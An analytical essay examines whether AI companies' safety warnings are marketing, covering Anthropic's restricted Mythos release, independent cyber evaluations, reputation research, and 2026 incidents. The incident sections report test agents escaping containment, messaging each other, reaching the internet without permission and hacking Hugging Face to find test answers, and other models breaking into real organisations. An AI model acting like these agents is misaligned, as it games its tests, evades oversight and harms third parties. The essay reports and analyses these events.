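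Anthropic soon widened access. It extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 came with new safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

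Anthropic also launched Mythos 5 that day, for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Access later stopped for a time, and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations only after the US government approved. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every restriction on these models was Anthropic's own choice. By October, the company had a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and it later offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

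Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to release models like Mythos widely, once it had better safeguards, and it didn't release Mythos Preview itself. So the release of Fable 5 two months later doesn't by itself show that the danger was never very serious, as a critic might say. The release is consistent with the original warning if the safeguards worked. Otherwise, the warning looks exaggerated or the release looks reckless. Amodei admitted in November that Anthropic's classifiers were not good enough, but he was referring to more capable models, so his admission doesn't settle whether the classifiers were good enough for Fable 5 in June.

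### Altman's bomb shelter

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" within weeks of the announcement. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was like someone who announces that they have built a bomb and then says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in fewer hands.

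The comparison is unfair about the $100 million, which was the value of credits Anthropic was giving away, but it is fairer about the later prices. Altman also had an obvious interest in the matter, because his company competes with Anthropic and he was promising to release its own models more broadly.

Broad release can be a competitive tactic too. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers, before OpenAI's rival Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". If withholding a model and giving one away can both help a company commercially, outsiders can't infer much about its motives from the choice alone.

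OpenAI later restricted a model for the same reason as Anthropic. In September 2026, it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI has also warned publicly that AI is creating "clear new dangers" for computer security and that the situation calls for extreme caution. Anyone who accepts Altman's criticism of Anthropic would have to ask whether these statements were marketing too. Altman had allowed for such restrictions in *Our principles*, where he wrote days after the podcast that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience.

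### The case for calling it marketing

The marketing argument starts from the idea that a dangerous model must be a powerful one. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. The inference is reasonable for Mythos, because Anthropic says the model's hacking ability comes from its general skill at coding and reasoning. A business that believes the warning therefore also learns that the model is good at programming.

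The inference is less reliable for other dangers. A model that ignores its instructions may be dangerous, but few businesses would want one. GPT-2 raised fears about spam, which can be a nuisance even when it is badly written. Warnings about extinction mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for example, he spoke of what AI could do by the end of the decade, which is little evidence of how good the chatbots on sale now are.

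The argument also depends on power attracting buyers and investors. Serazio thinks it does, because only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify such enormous investments. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, notes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced Mythos. The share sale went very well, but this is weak evidence for the theory, since Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast. It would be better evidence if sales or valuation rose more after a warning than after an ordinary launch. The company also can't sell a model to customers while withholding it from them, so any benefit has to come from its other products, its reputation or later sales.

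Another version of the argument, made by critics in the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), is that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the damage AI companies are already doing. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, adds that if companies make their technology sound almost supernatural, people may feel powerless and look to those same companies for protection.

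The concern that warnings draw attention away from present harms is plausible for extinction warnings, but it applies poorly to GPT-2 and Mythos. OpenAI was warning about phishing and fake news, and Anthropic about flaws in software that people were already using. Even with extinction, attention to one danger doesn't have to reduce attention to another, because someone who becomes worried about AI in general may support rules on both. To support their claim, critics would need to show that coverage of present harms, or legislation about them, fell when companies issued their warnings.

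Vallor's point about dependence is more relevant to Mythos. Anthropic decided which organisations could use the model to protect themselves, and other software companies had to hope that it had chosen well. However, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, which it would be unlikely to want if it aimed to make others depend on it.

Olson describes another way warnings might help a company. Research going back to the 1940s shows that people can be more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. An AI company that talks about the dangers of its product may therefore seem more honest about everything else. This weakens the usual reason to trust unflattering statements, which is that the speaker loses by making them.

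All these points concern the effects of a warning. They don't by themselves show that a company gave the warning to get those effects, and Serazio doesn't claim that it did. He says warnings from people such as Amodei and Coxon are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and that the risks may be real.

### Alexander's replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the cynical theories clearly false and gives three reasons.

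He argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

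Alexander's other examples are people who left AI companies. Kokotajlo put $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Their warnings are hard to explain as attempts to raise a share price.

This reply works well against the claim that companies invented the fear, but it has some gaps. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he was affiliated with an AI company when he formed his views. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer a survey about AI risk. More importantly, the survey asked about AI in general. Whether or not researchers fear extinction, they could think that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 or that Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos.

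Alexander's second reply is that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more joined the field. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

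These records are strong evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, because he could not have been promoting Anthropic's shares eight years before the company started. But the records don't rule out commercial influence on the timing, wording or publicity of his later warnings, since someone who sincerely believes a warning may also notice that it attracts investors.

Founders worried about AI's dangers may have had an advantage in building AI companies if their concern helped them recruit talented staff. The industry could then have many leaders whose warnings are both sincere and good for business, without anyone having planned it.

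Altman's early statements are harder to classify. According to the BBC article, he said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark supports Alexander, because Altman was already talking about the danger, but he was also already connecting it with business.

Finally, Alexander argues, with good reason, that these warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as a corporate plot. A company that says its product could kill everyone gives legislators a reason to restrict it and plaintiffs something to quote. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and frightening people seems unlikely to make them like it.

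But a strategy can be bad for the industry and still good for one company, especially if that company looks more responsible than its competitors. The reply is also much more convincing about warnings of extinction than about a restricted release. Anthropic's message in April was that it had a very powerful model, was being careful with it, and already had some of the world's largest companies using it, which could also have been good marketing.

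### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

Outsiders can learn something from a warning without knowing the company's motive. How much they learn depends on how much more often the company would warn about a dangerous model than about a safe one.

Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the company will say so with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the company will still say it is with probability 0.3, perhaps because it is nervous or wants publicity. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and the company warns about 180 of them. The other 800 are safe, but the company warns about 240 of those too. A warning therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.2 to 180/420, or about 0.43.

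Someone who believes the marketing argument might think the company would call 60% of its safe models dangerous. That would mean 480 false alarms, so a warning would raise this person's belief that a model is dangerous to only 180 / 660, or 27%.

Now suppose an independent organisation tests the model, and its test is eight times as likely to come out positive for a dangerous model as for a safe one. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by eight. The first outsider's odds rise from 180:240 to 1,440:240, a probability of 0.86.

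| Chance that the company calls a safe model dangerous | Belief after the warning | Belief after a positive test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the company warns about dangerous and safe models equally often, so outsiders learn nothing from the warning. A positive test result still raises their belief that the model is dangerous from 0.20 to 0.67. People who disagree strongly about the company's honesty can therefore reach fairly similar beliefs once they have a good test. If the test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a negative result would lower the first outsider's belief from 0.43 to 0.14.

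The example also shows that a company's sincerity doesn't prove its warnings are informative. Honest but anxious staff might raise as many false alarms as marketers who exaggerate danger for publicity. Brundage's defence of the motives behind GPT-2 and Altman's later view that the fear was misplaced can both be right.

The false-alarm rate depends partly on how selectively a company issues warnings. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it would soon launch a Claude Opus model that didn't pose the same level of risk. That makes its warning about Mythos more informative than one from a company that called every new model too dangerous. Outsiders can learn much less about any particular model from Amodei's general warnings about AI, because he would probably have made them no matter which model Anthropic had just built.

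### What independent tests found

Olson admitted that it was difficult to tell from outside whether Anthropic was exaggerating about Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was in a better position to judge, and it published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of its tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it also completed more than 85% of the easier, apprentice-level tasks, but other leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, performed about as well on those.

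Mythos Preview stood out more in long attacks. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to explore and fully take over, and estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack the industrial ones.

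These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. They don't test its more ambitious claim that the model surpasses all but the most skilled humans, or confirm that it found thousands of serious flaws. The institute's test networks were also easier to attack than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, although the institute hadn't tested it on any.

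The tests may also have understated what the model could do. The institute limited each attempt at the simulations to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

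Other developers were not far behind Anthropic. In February, the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. This supports Anthropic's prediction in April that such capabilities would soon spread. It also means that restricting its own model could give defenders only a short head start. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-2, which it could delay but couldn't stop other groups from replicating.

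It is harder to tell whether defenders needed the head start. OpenAI eventually released the model it had withheld, and could then look for the misuse it had feared. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted and gave the public a different model with more safeguards. A lack of attacks using Mythos Preview could therefore mean the danger was small or that the restriction worked.

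## After an incident, is it worse to look dangerous or incompetent?

A company that warns about a model before releasing it can decide what to say and when. Once its models have broken into someone else's systems, it has to explain a failure that other people may already know about. It can say the model was too capable for its controls, which makes the model sound powerful but gives lawmakers a reason to restrict it. Or it can say somebody set up a test wrongly, which makes the company look careless but the technology sound manageable, because people can correct a setting.

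OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents to explain in 2026. The incidents were not alike, so the companies' explanations may differ because of the facts rather than because of what each company wanted people to think.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used fewer safeguards than its released models have, to measure the most they could do. AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a task by themselves, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

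Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

When OpenAI published its technical findings on 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen signs of trouble before the attack. OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that in late May one of the company's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some of the gaps, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the messages or what they meant. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and within days the agents were attacking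 Hugging Face.

### Two reputations

Mishina, Block and Mannor (2012), in *The path dependence of organizational reputation*, distinguish a company's capability reputation (what outsiders believe about its competence) from its character reputation (what they believe about its honesty and intentions). They argue that companies build and lose the two in different ways. Their article is theoretical and draws on earlier psychological research rather than a new experiment.

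When people judge competence, they give more weight to successes than to failures. Emily Block, interviewed in *Bad Rap Against Your Reputation?* (Hardy, 2012), compared this to a student who has always had A grades and then gets a B. People assume she had something on her mind, not that she can't get an A. When they judge character, they give more weight to failures because they expect decent behaviour and give little credit for it. A single scandal can therefore outweigh years of decent behaviour.

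This can be reasonable, not just a bias. Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that a company is competent and 80% sure that it is honest. In a given year, a competent company has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and an incompetent one has a 30% chance. An honest company would cover up an accident 1% of the time, and a dishonest one 30% of the time.

| Outsider's belief | Company is competent | Company is honest |
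|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After one accident (left) or one cover-up (right) | 57% | 12% |
| After a later success (left) or a later honest disclosure (right) | 96% | 17% |

In the last row, the assumed probability of the success is 0.2 for a competent company and 0.01 for an incompetent one, so the success is very strong evidence of competence. Dishonest companies can make honest disclosures when it suits them. If an honest company would make this disclosure with probability 0.95 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the disclosure restores very little trust.

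If outsiders reason like this, OpenAI might not have lost much by looking incompetent. The attack was a failure of containment, but it also showed that OpenAI could build very capable models, and people give more weight to displays of skill than to failures.

However, building a model and containing it are different skills. One impressive result can prove that a company builds capable models, but even a careless company may go a long time without a breach, so no single success proves that it contains them well. Outsiders have to judge containment mostly by its failures, as they do honesty, so a lapse may do more lasting damage than the theory predicts. Repeated failures are also harder to excuse than a single one. California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

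### Apologies and denials

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested how people respond to the two kinds of failure. 200 students watched a filmed job interview with a tax accountant, in which the recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it deliberately, a failure of integrity.

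The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The researchers randomly assigned students to the four versions and asked them to rate her on scales from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interview and then read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table leaves out the students who read that she was innocent.

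| Accusation and response | Integrity, before any ruling | Likelihood of hiring, before any ruling | Integrity, after guilty ruling | Likelihood of hiring, after guilty ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Didn't know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Cheated, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Cheated, denied it | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

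Before any ruling, apologizing for a failure of competence worked better than denying it, but the reverse was true for a failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that an apology both confirms guilt and promises improvement. People readily believe that someone can learn the tax rules. But they also believe that only dishonest people cheat, so confessing to cheating does more harm than the promise can repair.

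The students rated the competence of the applicant accused of cheating at about 5.7, compared with 4.5 for the one accused of ignorance. But when the applicants apologised, students were less willing to hire the one accused of cheating. This suggests that a company can't rely on looking capable if it also looks untrustworthy.

A developer whose model turns out to be unexpectedly powerful may have done nothing wrong, though. A model's danger reflects on the company's character only if managers knew about it and took the risk anyway, or misled people about it.

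The experiment also shows how much harm an unproven accusation can do. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the applicant's average integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 after they heard that she might have cheated. Her denial in the main experiment brought it back only to 4.39.

### Do people judge companies in the same way?

Kim and colleagues studied students' reactions to one job applicant they had never met. A company has a history with its customers and regulators, and it can do things an applicant can't, such as dismissing staff or creating an oversight committee. It is also harder to say what a company knew. One team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in May, but the people handling the July outage didn't understand the messages' importance. Those people could have made a sincere statement that left out something the company knew.

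*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) describes a similar experiment about a company. In it, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In some versions the evidence was weak, and in others it included hidden-camera footage of a bribe. The company either apologised or denied the allegations.

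Fuoli and colleagues found that even when there was footage, a denial did more than an apology to restore the students' view of the company's integrity and benevolence, and was about as effective on the other measures. They had expected the apology to work better in that case. They measured only immediate reactions, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a court later convicted the company.

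There is some support from real companies. In ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), a researcher describes a study of media coverage in the seven days after companies responded to a crisis, which found that an apology could make things worse by confirming that the company had lacked integrity. But *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology could repair trust better than an excuse or a refusal because people found it more credible. The apology also had a drawback that worked against this benefit, so the evidence on how companies should respond to an ethical failure is mixed.

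The evidence is more consistent for accidents. Fuoli and colleagues note that earlier experiments on corporate crises mostly found apologies more effective than denials, and that most involved accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products. If people see an accident as a failure of competence, these results match what Kim and colleagues found for individuals.

Companies may also want to share the blame. *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006) compared apologies in which the speaker took all the blame with apologies that put some of it on outside causes. Taking all the blame worked better after a failure of competence, and sharing it worked better after a failure of integrity. A company that admits a technical mistake but blames its contractor may therefore lose some of the benefit of admitting it.

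### OpenAI's warning shot and California's answer

In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said that without proper safeguards, capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and that many other companies' models would soon be as capable.

OpenAI accepted some of the blame. It acknowledged that it had missed the significance of earlier events, and found that something in its training may have encouraged the agents to cheat. It had also given them tasks that might have had no solution. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security.

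Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He complained that stories about the attack "have evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He blames the attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. His lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.

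OpenAI and Bonta agree on much of what happened. The attack required both capable agents and inadequate controls. They disagree about how much OpenAI should have known beforehand. The word "unprecedented" suggests that the company could reasonably have been surprised, while "foreseeable" suggests that it should have anticipated the attack.

OpenAI's own timeline supports Bonta on oversight. If a company sees its agents reach the internet without permission in May, it can foresee that they might do it again in July, even if it can't predict whom they will attack. The claim about culture needs more evidence, such as managers overruling a warning or refusing to postpone a test. Two teams can fail to share information even in a cautious company. Bonta's claims are still allegations, made by a litigant who wants to win his case.

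He also uses OpenAI's past warnings against it. The complaint says the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The more often a company says its technology is dangerous, the harder it is to excuse weak controls, so a company that emphasizes the danger to avoid looking incompetent may look incompetent anyway.

Other critics think OpenAI gained from the incident. In *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, Scott applies the marketing argument to such disclosures and calls them "the confession that sells". OpenAI did include some promotion in its first announcement, where it praised the models' abilities, mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model", and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its technology.

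But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not choose whether or when the story came out. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, which made the model less useful as an advertisement for a coming product.

Some of the drama came from the press. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a much drier statement by Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." OpenAI also said that the models had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). These accounts make the models sound less sinister, but not necessarily safer, because an agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

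### Blaming a misconfiguration

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the security company Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later counted four incidents and attributed them all to "a misconfiguration" in tests that Irregular had built. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

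This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got past controls that should have contained them, while Anthropic's models started with an open connection. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a deliberate escape, and that one attack stopped when the model concluded that the system was real.

Even so, the misconfiguration is only part of the explanation, because a weaker model with the same connection might not have broken into anything. In one attack the model stopped, and if a model could sometimes recognise a real system, Anthropic also has to explain why its models didn't always recognise one, or didn't always stop when they did.

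According to Scott, Meta blamed its own incident on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and Irregular replied that it had no "current open issues" with its setup, which doesn't rule out earlier ones. Irregular also helped Anthropic with its review and began its own investigation. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, it called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". Irregular had an obvious interest in spreading responsibility, but cooperation might well have helped, since Anthropic's problem was partly a misunderstanding between two companies.

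OpenAI's July announcement doesn't support Scott's claim that OpenAI, too, blamed Irregular. In it, OpenAI describes an internal test in its own research environment and doesn't blame any contractor.

Even if Irregular made the mistake, the AI companies had hired it and could have checked its work. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it planned tighter controls over tests run by third parties. Meta's statement, at least as Scott reports it, blames the contractor entirely. The 2006 experiment suggests that blaming the contractor was probably the less effective choice if people see a misconfigured test as a failure of competence.

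Google disclosed its own incidents after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, so whatever cause Google gives, outsiders also have to ask whether they would have heard about the incidents if the newspaper hadn't asked.

### Four accounts and four audiences

After an incident, a company can blame a dangerous model, human error, both, or an industry-wide problem. OpenAI has used at least three of these explanations. In July it emphasised the models' abilities, and in August it blamed both the models and its own failings. When California sued, a spokesperson said the case appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

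In the grid below, "evidence" means people reacted this way or made this argument in 2026. "Indirect" means the entry relies on research about other companies, and "inference" means it relies only on the audience's likely interests.

| Account | Regulators | Customers | Investors | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Evidence: calls for restrictions followed | Inference: impressive, but risky to connect to their own systems | Inference: valuable technology, but more regulation | Evidence: California argues that OpenAI knew the danger; no ruling yet |
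| Human error | Evidence: California blames management and culture | Indirect: more blame if the harm is severe | Indirect: reassuring if managers can fix the cause | Inference: may count as an admission of carelessness |
| Both | Evidence: did not prevent a lawsuit | Inference: believable, but gives two reasons to worry | Inference: harder and more expensive to fix | Inference: helps to prove both a known danger and weak controls |
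| Industry-wide problem | Inference: a reason to regulate every developer | Inference: little reason to change supplier | Inference: protects the company against rivals, but not the industry | Inference: a weak excuse unless careful rivals failed too |

There is less evidence about regulators than the grid may suggest. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on AI two days after OpenAI's announcement, but there might have been just as many if OpenAI had blamed a faulty setting. Bonta sued over what OpenAI did and what it had said about its safeguards, not over the explanation it chose in August. Admitting to both causes didn't protect the company from his lawsuit, but a less candid account might have led to a worse outcome.

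*The Antecedents and Consequences of Defensive Attributions in Product-Harm Crises* (Silvera, Laufer and colleagues, 2010) found that customers blamed a company more when its product did more serious harm. By that measure, OpenAI may have been fairly lucky. It said that its agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. The same mistake might have led to much more blame if the agents had attacked a hospital.

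Investors may react better to an incident blamed on human error than to one blamed on a dangerous model. CFO describes a study of companies between 1975 and 1995 by Larissa Tiedens, Fiona Lee and Christopher Peterson. Companies that blamed poor results on specific causes under their own control had better stock performance the following year than those that didn't. Investors may have been reassured that managers knew what to fix. Or better-run companies may be more willing to admit mistakes and would have done well anyway.

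The industry-wide account is partly true, but it is less useful as a defence of OpenAI because other developers' problems don't explain why OpenAI resumed its tests after seeing agents reach the internet without permission.

### Is it worse to look dishonest?

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. He says in his complaint that the company assured the public its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, then answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent, published detailed technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with his office.

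The second experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that this accusation could do more harm than the attack itself. When the accountant was guilty only of not knowing the rules, students rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised, but at 2.62 if she had falsely denied the mistake. The lower rating was almost the same as that of the applicant who admitted to cheating.

Lying also mattered more than the original fault when students decided whether to hire her. The guilty applicants who apologised scored 4.21 and 4.07, while those who lied scored 2.85 and 2.82. If customers choose AI suppliers similarly, they might forgive a dangerous model or a careless test more easily than a false account of what happened.

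But when someone had cheated, the students rated her integrity just as low whether she confessed or lied, and were no less willing to take a risk on her if she lied. Kim and colleagues worry that this gives dishonest people little reason to confess. If people judge companies the same way, a company would have a lot to lose by hiding an honest mistake, but may have little to lose by continuing to deceive people once it has started.

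According to Hardy, Mishina and colleagues advise companies to respond to damage to their character by discrediting the source of the bad news, limiting its spread or changing what it seems to mean. That might protect a reputation for a while, but it is risky for an AI company whose victims have their own records, whose staff may resign and speak publicly, and whose regulators can issue subpoenas.

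Publicising good work may not help much either. Block gives the example of BP, which advertised its environmental initiatives after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, while people were seeing oil-covered beaches on television. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards, two days after California sued. It was more relevant than BP's advertisements because it addressed the failure itself, but people who already believed Bonta had little reason to trust it without outside checks.

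OpenAI's record of candour about the attack is mixed. In July, it said its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and didn't mention the signs from May. It had connected its agents to the attack only the day before, so it may not have known about those signs yet. Other AI executives soon demanded more information, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Waiting to comment can look evasive, but it reduces the risk of giving a false account.

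In August, OpenAI disclosed the missed signs itself. This is quite good evidence of honesty, since the admission was embarrassing and useful to anyone who wanted to sue. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and the research group Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore excluded the period when OpenAI's staff first missed the problem.

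OpenAI and California also disagree about how the attack was discovered. California's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August summary says that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that the company traced the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Records of who contacted whom first should settle this. If they contradict the summary, OpenAI will have given an inaccurate public account of the incident, which is more serious than slow monitoring.

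Anthropic's decision to disclose the incidents is better evidence of its honesty than its explanation of them. Anthropic says it began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic might have been able to keep them secret. However, outsiders know only about the incidents that Anthropic's own review found.

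## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they publicise?

It is hard to tell how often AI companies keep their safety promises, even those made publicly at the White House, because a company that keeps a promise and one that ignores it may both publish nothing about it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. xAI has no score because it didn't sign.

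The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that the answer was yes. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

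Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involved considerable judgement. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and chose a final answer.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 4.

| Commitment | Average of all 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
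|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Have testers attack models | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
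| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All 30 questions | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |

Protecting model weights is the commitment with the lowest average score, whether that average is the 23% in Wang and colleagues' detailed results or the 17% in their abstract. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed results but is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored nothing. Counting Palantir as zero gives the 17% average.

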